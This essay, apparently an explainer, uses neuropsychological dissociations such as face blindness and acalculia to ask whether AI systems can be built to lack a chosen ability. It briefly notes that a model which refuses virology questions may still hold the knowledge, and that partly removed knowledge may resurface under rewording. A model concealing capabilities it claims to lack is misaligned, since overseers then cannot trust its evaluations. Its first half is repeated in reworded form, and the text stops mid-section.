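# What selective losses in human cognition suggest about AI systems built to lack an ability

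## Dissociations in people and missing abilities in AI

Brain damage sometimes takes away one mental ability and leaves most of the others in place. A Swiss woman known in the scientific literature as PS suffered a head injury in 1992 and recovered well, except that she can no longer recognise people by their faces. *A simple behavioral evaluation test of human face identity recognition* (Volfart, Michel and Rossion, 2025) reports that when she had to pick out the one famous person in each of 50 sets of three photographs, she was right 36% of the time, about what guessing would give. She scored 100% when she had to pick out the same celebrities' written names from among invented ones.

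PS had learned to recognise faces, read and reason during one ordinary upbringing. Large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots, also acquire many abilities through one broad learning process, and the term general learner covers both. Some proposals for safer AI depend on deliberately giving a general learner a gap like the one PS has. The system would be good at most things but unable, for example, to predict how a particular person will react to an argument, or to explain how to make a virus more contagious. Patients such as PS show that a person can lack one ability and largely keep the rest. Whether developers can produce the same result in a machine, for an ability they choose, is much less certain.

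### What counts as a dissociation

Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage changes thought and behaviour, call a pattern like PS's a dissociation, in which one ability is impaired and another is spared or much less impaired. A single dissociation comes from one person or group. In a double dissociation, one person or group has lost ability A and kept B, while another has lost B and kept A. In a "classical" dissociation, the spared ability must be within the normal range. The invented scores below assume that healthy people score between 80 and 100 on both tests.

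| Invented patient | Recognising faces | Recognising written names | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30 | 62 | Single dissociation, not classical: both scores are below normal |
| Ben | 30 | 93 | Single dissociation, and a classical one |
| Carla | 91 | 35 | Classical dissociation in the other direction; with Ben, a double dissociation |

Ben may have scored worse on faces only because faces are harder than names, in which case any damage would show up on faces first. Researchers value patients like Carla because their scores make that explanation unlikely. A healthy person can, by chance, score just below the cut-off on one test and just above it on another, so Crawford and Garthwaite (2005), in *Evaluation of Criteria for Classical Dissociations in Single-Case Studies*, also require the gap between a patient's two scores to be unusual among healthy people.

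Real patients' losses are less clear-cut than Ben's. PS meets the criteria for a classical dissociation on accuracy but not on speed. She took an average of 4.4 seconds to pick out a famous name, compared with 1.6 seconds for people her age. Volfart and colleagues reasonably attribute her slowness to a small blind spot near the centre of her vision, which hides part of a written word, and to damage close to a brain region involved in reading. Neither has much to do with knowing who people are. Still, reporting only her accuracy would have made her loss look more clear-cut than it is.

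The comparison task also matters, because selectivity is how far a loss is confined to its target, and measuring it requires testing for damage elsewhere. For a face-blind patient, written names are an easy comparison because they do not look like faces, while sheep are a harder one. Headway's *Recognising sheep but not people* (2012) recounts the case of WJ, who took up farming after three strokes left him unable to name almost any famous face. He recognised sheep 80 to 90% of the time and human faces only 25 to 50% of the time, while other sheep farmers, without brain damage, showed the reverse. His results are much stronger evidence of a narrow loss than a good score on names would have been.

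### Losing an ability and never developing it

PS and WJ have acquired deficits, meaning that each lost an ability that had developed normally. In a developmental deficit, the ability never developed normally. *The hidden identity of faces* (Wegrzyn, Garlichs and colleagues, 2019) describes J, a woman of 30 who reports that she cannot recognise her parents, her husband or her own reflection. She recognises objects normally, and the investigators found no evidence of brain injury.

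Four kinds of case come up again and again in the literature:

- Prosopagnosia, or face blindness, is the inability to identify people by their faces, and it has an acquired form (PS) and a developmental one (J). Voices and names often still work.
- Aphasia is a disturbance of language after brain damage. It can affect speaking, understanding, or both.
- Acalculia is the loss of the ability to calculate; children who never acquire normal number skills have developmental dyscalculia.
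- Savant profiles run the other way. A person with marked difficulties in most areas has one outstanding skill, often in music, drawing or working out the weekday of a distant date.

In calculation, one loss is easily mistaken for another. Ardila and Rosselli (2019), in *Cognitive Rehabilitation of Acquired Calculation Disturbances*, distinguish primary acalculia, a loss of the grasp of number itself, from secondary acalculia, in which arithmetic fails because of a problem with something else, such as language, reading or attention. A patient with primary acalculia may judge 97 to be larger than 112 because they compare the digits and ignore their position. Ardila and Rosselli also cite a study of 98 patients with left-sided brain damage. Language and calculation problems tended to occur together, but 19 patients had aphasia without acalculia and six had acalculia without aphasia. Two abilities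 can therefore usually fail together but sometimes fail separately, and anyone who wants to know whether they are separable has to explain both facts.

Acquired and developmental deficits can produce the same test results, which has led researchers to explain them in the same way: damage destroys one component of an adult's mind, and in a child that component fails to form while the rest develops normally. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, tested this reasoning on small artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. They trained a network to produce the past tenses of English verbs and cut connections at random, either before or after training. Cutting 2.5% of the connections after training lowered accuracy on regular verbs from 100% to about 90%. They had to cut 80%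 before training to do the same harm. Cutting connections in a trained network removes stored knowledge, whereas cutting them before training only reduces the network's capacity to learn, and it can still learn using the connections that remain.

Early damage can also do more harm than later damage. When Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith added random noise to the units' activity, an amount that a trained network could tolerate prevented an untrained one from learning anything.

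A second experiment, which tested selectivity more directly, used a network with two routes from input to output. One route tended to specialise in regular verbs and the other in irregular ones. When either route was damaged before training, the intact route took over part of its work, and performance on all the verb types suffered. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith concluded that researchers should not assume that the rest of a developing system turns out normal. A published reply, *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2003), objected that no developmental disorder in children provides evidence for such altered development, and that the available evidence favours the view that the remaining abilities are normal in both kinds of deficit. The simulations can show only that one simple type of learning system behaves this way. The networks had a few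 dozen internal units and a vocabulary of about 500 verbs, so their percentages should not carry over to a modern language model or a child.

### AI systems designed with a gap

A restricted design is an AI system meant to be capable in general but to lack a chosen ability or body of knowledge. The main kinds differ in what they leave out:

- no detailed models of people, so that the system could do science or engineering but could not work out what a given person believes or wants;
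- no goals of its own, so that it would answer questions or explain evidence without acting to bring anything about;
- no knowledge of a dangerous field, such as the parts of virology that would help someone make a weapon;
- competence in one field only, which stretches the definition, since the gap is then far larger than what remains.

To create such a gap, developers can train a model on everything and then try to remove the unwanted part, for which the nearest human parallel is brain damage in an adult. Or they can try to arrange the training so that the ability never forms, which is closer to a developmental deficit. The studies of PS, WJ and J do not discuss AI, so the parallel is an inference from them. It is useful because it turns a vague question about machines into two more definite ones: how cleanly can developers remove an ability once a model has learned it, and how normal are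 a model's other abilities when one never formed? But the parallel is inexact in at least three ways.

Brain lesions are accidents. A stroke kills whatever tissue the blocked or burst artery supplied, regardless of where one ability ends and the next begins. Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023), in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, recall the view of the neurologist Kurt Goldstein (1878–1964) that a lesion seldom affects a single function, and that one function rarely vanishes completely while the others stay intact. Losses in patients may be untidy only because lesions are imprecise. In that case, AI developers might remove an ability more cleanly, since they can inspect and alter a network far more precisely than a stroke alters a brain. But the abilities may also be so entangled that no method could separate them more cleanly. Ramminger and colleagues make a similar point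 about the human evidence, noting that someone who believes in separate mental components can always reply that a messy case was not "pure" enough.

Brains also reorganise after injury, and patients can partly regain a lost function. When researchers test them months or years later, their scores reflect the recovery as well as the injury. An artificial network's connections, by contrast, do not change until someone trains it again, which may or may not restore the lost ability. In people, the timing of the damage also matters. According to *The rehabilitation of face recognition impairments*, the brain may make up for local damage around the time of birth, but it does not overcome whatever causes developmental face blindness.

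The third difference is, I think it is fair to say, the most serious for the parallel with J: developers choose the data.

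## Dissociations in people and missing abilities in AI

Brain damage sometimes takes away one mental ability and leaves most others in place. A Swiss woman known in the scientific literature as PS suffered a head injury in 1992 and recovered well, except that she can no longer recognise people by their faces. Volfart, Michel and Rossion (2025), in *A simple behavioral evaluation test of human face identity recognition*, report that when she had to pick out the one famous person in each of 50 sets of three photographs, she was right 36% of the time, about what guessing would give. When she saw the same celebrities' written names among invented ones, she scored 100%.

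PS had learned to recognise faces, to read and to reason through one ordinary upbringing. Large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind chatbots, also acquire many abilities through one broad learning process, so both can be called general learners. Some proposals for safer AI depend on deliberately giving a general learner a gap like the one PS has. The system would be good at most things but unable, say, to predict how a particular person will react to an argument, or to explain how to make a virus more contagious. Patients such as PS show that a person can lack one ability and largely keep the rest. It is much less certain that developers can create such a gap in a machine for an ability they choose.

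### What counts as a dissociation

Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage changes thought and behaviour, call a pattern like PS's a dissociation: one ability is impaired and another is spared, or much less impaired. A single dissociation is found in one person or group. A double dissociation requires two people or groups, one that has lost ability A but kept B, and another with the reverse pattern. A dissociation is "classical" only if the spared ability is within the normal range, not just less impaired than the other. The invented scores below assume that healthy people score between 80 and 100 on both tests.

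| Invented patient | Recognising faces | Recognising written names | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 30 | 62 | Single dissociation, not classical: both scores are below normal |
| Ben | 30 | 93 | Single dissociation, and a classical one |
| Carla | 91 | 35 | Classical dissociation in the other direction; with Ben, a double dissociation |

Ben's scores might only mean that faces are harder than names, in which case any damage would show up on faces first. Carla's scores make that unlikely, which is why researchers value patients like her. Chance could also explain a difference, since a healthy person can score just below the cut-off on one test and just above it on another. In *Evaluation of Criteria for Classical Dissociations in Single-Case Studies*, Crawford and Garthwaite (2005) therefore also require the gap between a patient's two scores to be unusual among healthy people.

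Real patients' losses are less clear-cut than Ben's. PS meets the criteria for a classical dissociation on accuracy but not on speed. She took an average of 4.4 seconds to pick out a famous name, while people her age took 1.6. Volfart and colleagues reasonably suggest that she was slow because a small blind spot near the centre of her vision hides part of a written word, and because some of her brain damage is close to a region involved in reading. Neither problem has much to do with knowing who people are, but reporting only her accuracy would make her loss look more clear-cut than it is.

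The comparison task also matters. Selectivity is how far a loss is confined to its target, so measuring it means looking for damage everywhere else. For a face-blind patient, written names are an easy comparison because they do not look like faces, and sheep are a harder one. Headway's *Recognising sheep but not people* (2012) recounts the case of WJ, who took up farming after three strokes left him able to name hardly any famous faces. He recognised sheep 80 to 90% of the time and human faces only 25 to 50% of the time, while other sheep farmers, without brain damage, did better with human faces than with sheep. WJ's results are much stronger evidence of a narrow loss than a good score on names would have been.

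### Losing an ability and never developing it

PS and WJ have acquired deficits, meaning that each lost an ability that had already developed. In a developmental deficit, the ability never developed normally. *The hidden identity of faces* (Wegrzyn, Garlichs and colleagues, 2019) describes J, a 30-year-old woman who reports that she cannot recognise her parents, her husband or herself in a mirror. She recognises objects normally, and the investigators found no evidence of brain injury.

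Prosopagnosia, or face blindness, can be acquired (PS) or developmental (J). Aphasia is a disturbance of language after brain damage and can affect speaking, understanding, or both. Acalculia is the loss of the ability to calculate, while children who never acquire normal number skills have developmental dyscalculia. By contrast, a person with a savant profile has marked difficulties in most areas but one outstanding skill, often in music, drawing or working out the weekday of a distant date.

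In calculation, one kind of loss is easily mistaken for another. Ardila and Rosselli (2019), in *Cognitive Rehabilitation of Acquired Calculation Disturbances*, separate primary acalculia, in which patients lose their grasp of number itself, from secondary acalculia, in which arithmetic fails because of another problem, such as one with language, reading or attention. A patient with primary acalculia may judge 97 to be larger than 112 because they compare the digits and ignore their position. Ardila and Rosselli also cite a study of 98 patients with damage to the left side of the brain. Language and calculation problems tended to occur together, yet 19 patients had aphasia without acalculia and six had acalculia without aphasia. Any account of whether the two abilities are separable has to explain both findings.

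Because acquired and developmental deficits can look the same on tests, researchers have been tempted to explain both by the loss of a single component of the mind, which is damaged in an adult or fails to form in a child while the rest develops normally. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith (2002), in *Are developmental disorders like cases of adult brain damage?*, tested this reasoning on small artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. They trained networks on the past tenses of English verbs and cut connections at random, either before or after training. Cutting 2.5% of the connections after training reduced accuracy on regular verbs from 100% to about 90%, but they had to cut 80% before training to cause the same loss. Connections in a trained network already store knowledge, whereas an untrained network loses only some of its capacity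 to learn and can still learn with the connections that remain.

Early damage can also do more harm than later damage. When Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith added random noise to the units' activity, an amount that had little effect on a trained network kept an untrained one from learning anything.

Their second experiment bears more directly on selectivity. This network had two routes from input to output, one of which tended to specialise in regular verbs and the other in irregular ones. When either route was damaged before training, the other developed differently. It took over part of the missing work, and performance on every type of verb suffered. Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith concluded that the remaining abilities of a developing system should not be assumed to be normal. *How connectionist simulations fail to account for developmental disorders in children* (2003), a published reply, objected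 that no developmental disorder in children provides evidence for such altered development, and that the available evidence favours normal remaining abilities in both kinds of deficit. The simulations can establish only that learning systems of one simple type behave this way. They used a few dozen internal units and about 500 verbs, so they are a poor guide to the percentages to expect in a modern language model or a child.

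### AI systems designed with a gap

A restricted design is an AI system meant to be capable in general but to lack a chosen ability or body of knowledge. The main kinds differ in what they leave out:

- detailed models of people, so that the system could do science or engineering but could not work out what a given person believes or wants;
- goals of its own, so that it would answer questions or explain evidence without acting to bring anything about;
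- knowledge of a dangerous field, such as the parts of virology that would help someone make a weapon;
- everything outside one field of competence, which stretches the definition, since the gap is then far larger than what remains.

Developers can try to build a model that lacks an ability by training it on everything and then removing the unwanted part. The nearest human parallel is brain damage in an adult. They can also arrange the training so that the ability never forms, which is closer to a developmental deficit. The studies of PS, WJ and J do not discuss AI design, so this parallel is an inference from them, and a loose one. It is still useful because it raises two specific questions about AI systems. One is how much removing a learned ability damages the others, and the other is how normally the rest develop when that ability never forms.

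Lesions are accidental, and a stroke kills whatever tissue the blocked or burst artery supplied, regardless of where one ability ends and the next begins. Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023), in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, recall the view of the physician Kurt Goldstein (1878–1964) that a lesion seldom affects a single function, and that one function rarely vanishes completely while the others stay intact. Patients' losses may be untidy only because strokes are imprecise, in which case a developer, who can alter a network far more precisely, might remove an ability more cleanly. But the abilities may equally be so entangled that even a precise change could not separate them.

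Brains also reorganise after an injury, so patients can partly regain a lost function, and scores from months or years later reflect the recovery as well as the damage. An artificial network's connections, however, stay as the developers left them until someone trains it again, at which point the lost ability may return. Timing also affects recovery in people. According to *The rehabilitation of face recognition impairments*, the brain may make up for local damage around the time of birth, but it does not spontaneously overcome whatever causes developmental disorders.

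The main weakness in the comparison with J is that developers choose an AI's training data. J presumably saw as many faces in childhood as anyone else, but something in her brain kept her from learning to tell them apart. An AI whose developers withhold material on a topic has the capacity to learn it but lacks the experience. An experiment described in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* offers a closer biological parallel. Researchers raised macaque monkeys for a year without letting them see a face, by having the human carers wear masks and using dividers to hide the other monkeys in the room. Brain scans then showed none of the regions that normally respond to faces, although regions for hands, bodies and scenes had formed in their usual places. Even after the monkeys began to see faces, the face regions never became as strong as in normally reared animals.

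An artificial network gave a different result. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed every image containing a face from the training material of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The network still had no significant deficit in telling faces apart, and it developed units that responded selectively to faces, though they were less specialised than usual. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, since the monkey result concerns brain regions and the network result includes performance. But the network result suggests that an ability can arise from training on related material.

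### Three senses of "absent"

Saying that a system lacks an ability may mean that it never learned the ability, that the ability was removed, or that the system has it but doesn't show it. AlexNet trained without faces was supposed to be an example of the first, but it turned out not to be. The third is the most troublesome for safety, because a chatbot that refuses every question about dangerous viruses may still know a great deal about them.

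Research on memory makes a similar distinction. *Semantic Dementia Shows both Storage and Access Disorders of Semantic Memory* contrasts storage disorders, in which the information is lost, with access disorders, in which the person cannot retrieve it. The difference is partly visible in behavior. Patients with access disorders tend to be inconsistent, failing on an item one day and managing it the next, and hints help them considerably, as *Disorders of representation and control in semantic cognition* notes.

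Face blindness is one example. In *Provoked overt recognition in acquired prosopagnosia using multiple different images* (2024), Pitcher, Caulfield and Burton tested Herschel, a British man who had lost most of his face recognition after two strokes. They showed him photographs of ten famous people, generally six of each, one at a time. For six of the ten people, he recognised none of the photographs. When he saw each person's photographs together, he identified three of those six people, including King Charles and Paul McCartney. An earlier patient, PV, could not name any of eight faces until researchers told her that all eight people shared a profession. She then said that they were politicians and named seven. She said these were the first faces she had recognised in 15 years, but when she later saw the same faces one at a time, she could not identify them.

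Both patients' hidden abilities were imperfect. Pitcher and colleagues think that Herschel's recognition system is damaged and unstable but not eliminated, which puts his ability somewhere between "removed" and "present but not shown". A partly successful attempt to remove knowledge from an AI could leave it in a similar state, where it would fail the standard test but might still answer a differently worded question correctly.

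Compensation means reaching a normal result by another route when the usual ability is missing. *Conceptualising compensation in neurodevelopmental disorders* discusses the possibility that some autistic people use remembered social rules in place of an intuitive sense of what others are thinking. This makes testing harder for neuropsychologists, because a good score no longer proves that the ability is there. The problem is worse for a developer who wants an AI that cannot manipulate people. The developer needs to prevent the manipulation itself, and a system with no general understanding of minds might still manage some of it by using a large enough stock of remembered facts about which arguments work on whom.

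## Three views of what the human evidence shows

Neuropsychologists mostly agree on what patients such as PS and WJ can and cannot do. They disagree about why such narrow losses are possible, which matters to anyone who hopes to build a capable AI system that lacks a chosen ability. Some think the mind has separate parts, which can fail one at a time. Others think mental abilities depend on one another so heavily that a clean loss is rare, or looks clean only because nobody tested enough. A third possibility is that patients reveal much about brains but very little about machines. Most of these researchers do not write about AI, so the conclusions about such systems are inferred from their work.

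### Abilities are separable

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this view its best-known form in 1983. He described a module as a mental system that does one kind of job largely on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* lists the nine features he attributed to modules. A module handles one kind of information, works fast, and runs whether or not the person wants it to. The rest of the mind has little access to its intermediate steps and receives only simple results from it. It has a fixed place in the brain, develops on a typical schedule and breaks down in typical ways. Fodor discussed the remaining feature, informational encapsulation, at greatest length. It means that a module cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind. For example, someone who has measured the two lines in an optical illusion and found them equal may still see one as longer.

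Recognising a face fits this description fairly well, but deciding whether to trust someone does not. Fodor limited modules to the mind's peripheral systems, chiefly perception. *The modular mind and psychiatry* (Ilie and Jaeggi, 2025) recounts that he assigned reasoning, problem-solving and decision-making to general-purpose processes that are not modular. Two abilities that AI designers want to leave out, modelling people in detail and having goals, look much more like these general-purpose processes than like face recognition. A strict reading of Fodor therefore gives little reason to expect that such abilities could be removed without affecting others.

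Many evolutionary psychologists go further than Fodor and hold that the whole mind is modular. They argue that a single general mechanism could not serve conflicting purposes well, such as finding food and avoiding infection, and that the number of possible actions would overwhelm it. But their definition of a module is much looser. Ilie and Jaeggi, who defend this version, drop most of Fodor's nine features and keep functional specialisation, meaning that a system's design fits a particular job.

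Researchers who work with patients also don't need all of Fodor's list. In *Cognitive Neuropsychology twenty years on* (2006), Caramazza and Coltheart acknowledge that they disagree about modules. Coltheart accepts Fodor's modules, while Caramazza assumes only that the mind has components. They agree that the components work fairly independently, which is what matters for interpreting patients. They think this independence is why local brain damage can take away one function and leave another.

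Inferring the organisation of a healthy mind from a patient's scores requires a further assumption, usually called subtractivity or transparency, that brain damage takes something away and leaves the remaining parts working as before. *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology* (Fischer-Baum and Campana, 2017) quotes Coltheart's version, which refers to diagrams in which boxes stand for mental processes and arrows for the information passing between them. In this version, damage can weaken or delete a box or an arrow, but it "cannot introduce new ones". If damage did create new processes, a patient's performance would show how the new arrangement works but reveal little about the old one.

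Research on Broca's aphasia illustrates this reasoning. People with this disorder speak haltingly and leave out much of the grammar. In the 1970s researchers attributed it to damage in a single grammar system that serves both speaking and understanding. Such damage should have disrupted both, but some patients had trouble only with producing grammatical sentences, and others only with understanding them, so researchers proposed two separate systems. They then had to divide the production system too, because some patients had difficulty with function words such as "the" and "of" but not with word endings, while others had the opposite pattern.

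Caramazza and Coltheart also explain why most patients have less selective losses than this. Suppose a mental system has *n* components and *m* pathways between them, and damage can affect each one independently. Then there are 2^(*n*+*m*) possible patterns of damage. With ten components and ten pathways, that is just over a million patterns, of which only 20 involve a single damaged part. They repeat a colleague's comparison of patients to snowflakes, no two of which are alike. On this account, highly selective losses should be rare even if every ability is fully separable, so their rarity is not evidence against the view.

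A more serious objection is that brains reorganise after an injury, so the remaining parts might no longer work as before. Fischer-Baum and Campana reply that the brain can change without changing how the mind works. When a stroke destroys the left-side region that normally responds most to written words, patients often show more activity in the matching region on the right. The same reading process may have moved there, or the right side may always have offered a slower route that healthy readers seldom use. Neither possibility involves a new kind of mental process, so neither contradicts subtractivity. Coltheart (2017) likewise concluded in *The assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology* that the field's main assumptions remain defensible.

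"Defensible" is a modest claim. Fischer-Baum and Campana grant that brain scans cannot yet show what reorganisation does to a patient's mental processes, and that researchers justify the assumptions pragmatically, by the success of the research built on them. This is a reasonable way to run a science, but it supports the assumptions less strongly than a direct test would.

If the view is right, each patient with a clean loss shows that restricted designs are possible, because the patient's mind is capable without an ability that people normally have. But these cases don't show how to build such a system, and they cover only the abilities that patients have actually lost. They also leave open how the patients acquired their remaining abilities.

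### Abilities are interdependent

PS could recognise faces for years before her injury, and she kept whatever that ability had helped her learn. People who think abilities are interdependent consider this kind of history essential. They think an ability draws on many processes that influence one another and grows out of earlier abilities.

The idea has a long history in Soviet psychology, in the work of Lev Vygotsky and Alexander Luria. Guiral (2026), in *Systemic neuropsychology*, restates it in modern terms, defining a mental function by the result it achieves rather than the parts that achieve it. The model is Nikolai Bernstein's finding that people can perform the same action with different patterns of muscle activity. Similarly, several combinations of brain regions may produce the same mental result, and the combination can change as a child grows up or a patient recovers. According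 to Guiral, basic language can rely on circuits that develop early, while more complex language depends on connections that mature late. If this is correct, there may be no single part whose removal would eliminate the ability.

Some of the best evidence for shared processing comes from defenders of modules. Ilie and Jaeggi point out that recognising a threat probably requires motion detection, memory, emotion and control of movement to work together. Theory of mind, or working out what others believe, want and intend, is even harder to assign to one place. Some researchers trace it to three large brain networks and others to five separate regions, and Ilie and Jaeggi think it builds on older abilities such as detecting where someone is looking. They also note that brain disease rarely stays within one module and usually spreads through highly connected regions. This is weaker evidence than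 it seems, because the route a disease takes through tissue may have little to do with how the abilities work.

The claim about growth is stronger than the claim about sharing. Karmiloff-Smith holds that specialised systems are largely a product of development, not its starting point. This implies that a child who lacks one ability will build the others differently. The verb-learning network with two routes is a small example. The philosopher McGeer (2007), in *Why neuroscience matters to cognitive neuropsychology*, adds that test scores can hide such a difference, because two people can reach the same score by different processes. Someone who has only the scores would conclude that a component had survived intact. For this reason, McGeer calls apparent modularity potentially "thoroughly deceptive".

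Critics also object to how researchers choose their cases, because whether a patient's loss looks pure depends partly on the researcher's theory. McGeer's example is deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that some researchers regard as a pure syndrome and others as a mixture of several problems. Researchers who interpret any such pattern as evidence of modules must also assume the claims about modules and subtraction that they should be using the pattern to test. Caramazza answered that observation depends on theory in every science and that critics should judge the method by its results. McGeer accepts that data always depend on theory, but thinks that evidence from the brain could test these particular assumptions and that researchers have no good reason to do without it.

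Patterson and Plaut argued in 2009 that the field relied almost exclusively on single cases and on dissociations, and that it should also study series of patients and count the abilities that fail together. Among the 98 patients with left-sided damage, only 25 had a problem with language or calculation but not both. A reader who saw only reports of striking cases would learn about patients like these 25 and get a poor idea of how often the two abilities fail together. Some critics doubt even the best dissociations. Martha Farah questioned whether the mind is as modular as the method requires, and Chater and Ganis (1991) concluded that a double dissociation "implies little" about the structure of the system that produced it.

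For AI, this view predicts one of two outcomes when developers leave out an ability. Suppose they keep a model from learning how people think. Beliefs and motives come up throughout history, law, fiction and ordinary conversation, so the model may become worse at all of these. Or it may work out people's motives from the material that remains, and the developers would wrongly believe they had restricted it. Something like the second outcome happened with AlexNet, which could still tell faces apart after training without them.

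Together, the two predictions make the interdependence view untestable unless its proponents say in advance which other abilities should suffer, or how the missing ability should return by another route. Otherwise, if other abilities suffer, that supports the view, and if they do not, its proponents can say that the system compensated.

### Brains are the wrong guide

Both of these views treat patients' losses as evidence about how mental abilities relate to one another, but those losses also depend on the layout of the brain. Two abilities may fail together because one artery supplies the regions behind both, even if neither ability needs the other, and abilities that work in much the same way may fail separately because their regions are far apart. A language model has no arteries, and its developers don't have to damage neighbouring parts together.

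A network trained on text has no evolutionary history. Ilie and Jaeggi think that natural selection shaped specialised mental systems to solve recurring problems of survival and reproduction. If they are right, face recognition may be separable in people because faces mattered to their ancestors. That would be no reason to expect a network trained on text to have a separate system for faces, or for virology. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this view with the view that the brain is mainly a general learning system, and argues that the two lead to different expectations about how AI will differ from people and about its safety. Human dissociations would be a better guide to AI if they came from learning than if they came from evolution.

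In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the fullest argument for expecting AI abilities to have their own pattern. They argue against the common assumption that all intelligent beings fall on one scale, with simple programs at the bottom, people further up and superintelligent machines at the top. They do not discuss brain damage or restricted designs.

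Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and a being can do well in some and badly in others. Giving it a single score would require sorting all these tasks into types and deciding how much each type counts, and they see no correct way to do this. One scheme might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another, just as plausible, a very different number. General intelligence therefore depends on how wide a range of goals a being can achieve in how wide a range of environments, and no single number can measure it.

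Chilson and Schwitzgebel attribute a being's particular strengths and weaknesses partly to its basic architecture, the environment that shaped it and its goals. Dogs resemble people in these respects more than octopuses do, and AI differs from people more than either animal does. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles human intelligence and "strange" to the degree that it does not. They distinguish outward familiarity, behaving as people do, from inward familiarity, doing so by the same mechanisms. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with failures that few people would have.

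Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image-recognition networks. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no change, yet the network puts it in the wrong category. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the networks understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer the explanation of Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose 2019 experiments indicated that the networks respond consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. The networks usually reach the same answers as people by a different method, so it is unsurprising that they make different mistakes. People make visual errors too, but optical illusions do not show that they lack general intelligence.

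Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that this shows the models have a humanlike range of abilities. Doing well on such puzzles may go along with other abilities in people, but that correlation may not hold outside our species. They add that even among humans, savants are exceptions to the expectation that someone outstanding in one area will be good in most others.

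This is a good argument against assuming that two abilities must go together in a machine because they go together in people, but it is weaker evidence on whether developers can separate them. An uneven profile shows that a system is better at some things than at others, which could be true even if all its abilities shared the same machinery. There is also reason to expect language models to resemble people somewhat, because they learn from human writing, in which knowledge about illness, motives and technology is already mixed together in human ways. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept this because they treat familiarity as a matter of degree, but it makes the human evidence more relevant to a chatbot than to an octopus.

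Setting the human evidence aside entirely is not by itself a reason for optimism or pessimism about restricted designs, because it removes an argument for separability as well as an argument against it. AI abilities could be harder to separate than human ones, since a model may use the same internal connections for virology and for the rest of biology, and ordinary training does nothing to keep the two apart. They could also be easier to separate, since developers control the data and the connections and can train a second copy to see what difference a change made, a comparison neurologists cannot make with a patient.

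### An earlier argument from brains to AI

People were using neuroscience to argue about AI well before today's language models. In *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed about whether intelligence has a simple core. According to Hanson's account, *Debating Yudkowsky*, the motion was that whoever first set off an "intelligence explosion" would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming or industry had of theirs. This would be more likely if a few insights were enough to build a powerful mind.

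Yudkowsky guessed that about ten more major insights were missing. He said that humans have only about 30,000 genes, and that the cortex has 52 major areas on each side, almost exactly the same areas as in chimpanzees. Hanson compared the brain to New York City, which is powerful because it contains many useful things, not because of a clever plan.

They also disagreed about the general factor, or *g*, which summarizes the positive correlation among scores on nearly all cognitive tests. Hanson argued that this correlation does not require a central ability that an engineer could build. It might arise because people who are clever in one way tend to have children with people who are clever in another. In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky later called *g* "pretty weak evidence" for his side and described the mind as a few major systems that cooperate,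 just as the body has one heart and not a hundred small ones.

*Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, a later essay by the person who made the partial transcript, uses evidence from patients to argue that tasks which feel effortless can require their own specialised and probably complicated brain wiring. It cites people with aphasia and a man, described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who examined a glove and called it "a continuous surface" but could not say what it was. This is a fair objection to calling the brain simple, but it does not settle the dispute, because a brain could develop many specialised regions through one fairly simple learning process.

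### Where the views disagree

Restricted AI designs depend on five disputed questions. The two speakers in 2011 disagreed about one of them, the shared core, although neither was asking how to leave an ability out of an AI. The entries below give the answers we would expect from someone who held each view.

| Question | Abilities are separable | Abilities are interdependent | Brains are the wrong guide |
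|---|---|---|---|
| What does a double dissociation prove? | The two abilities use at least partly different components | Little on its own, since a system without separate parts might produce one | Something about brains, and perhaps nothing about AI |
| How narrow can a loss be? | Very narrow, when the damage happens to affect a single component | Less narrow than it looks, once researchers test enough other abilities | It depends on the layout of the brain, which AI does not share |
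| What happens if an ability never forms? | The others develop normally | The others develop differently, or another route replaces the missing ability | It depends on how developers train the system |
| How much do different abilities share? | Little enough for one to fail alone | Enough for most losses to spread | The amount in people need not match the amount in AI |
| What should artificial networks show? | Parts that developers can remove with little other damage | Wider damage, or the return of the missing ability | Possibly either, and only this evidence counts |

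A person can take answers from different columns for different abilities. Fodor's position was close to separability for perception and to interdependence for reasoning, and the right answer may differ between virology and theory of mind. The view in the last column leads to hardly any predictions about patients, so testing it requires comparing people with networks. If abilities divided quite differently in the two, human cases would be a poor guide to AI. If they divided in the same way, arteries and ancestry could not fully explain the human pattern, although a language model might have learned that pattern from human writing.

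## What a double dissociation proves

Two of the invented patients, Ben and Carla, have opposite losses. Ben does badly with faces and well with written names, and Carla does the reverse. Hans-Lukas Teuber, the psychologist who introduced the term double dissociation in 1955, called such a pattern "what is needed for conclusive proof" that two functions are separate. Davies (2010) points out in *Double Dissociation* that other researchers had rejected that claim on logical grounds by 1968. A double dissociation does prove something, but much less than Teuber's phrase suggests.

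### Why one patient is not enough

Ben's scores alone might mean only that faces are harder than names. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, compare such cases to the many people who can walk but can hardly run. Running uses the same legs and lungs as walking but demands more of them. Neuropsychologists call a dissociation that arises this way a resource artefact.

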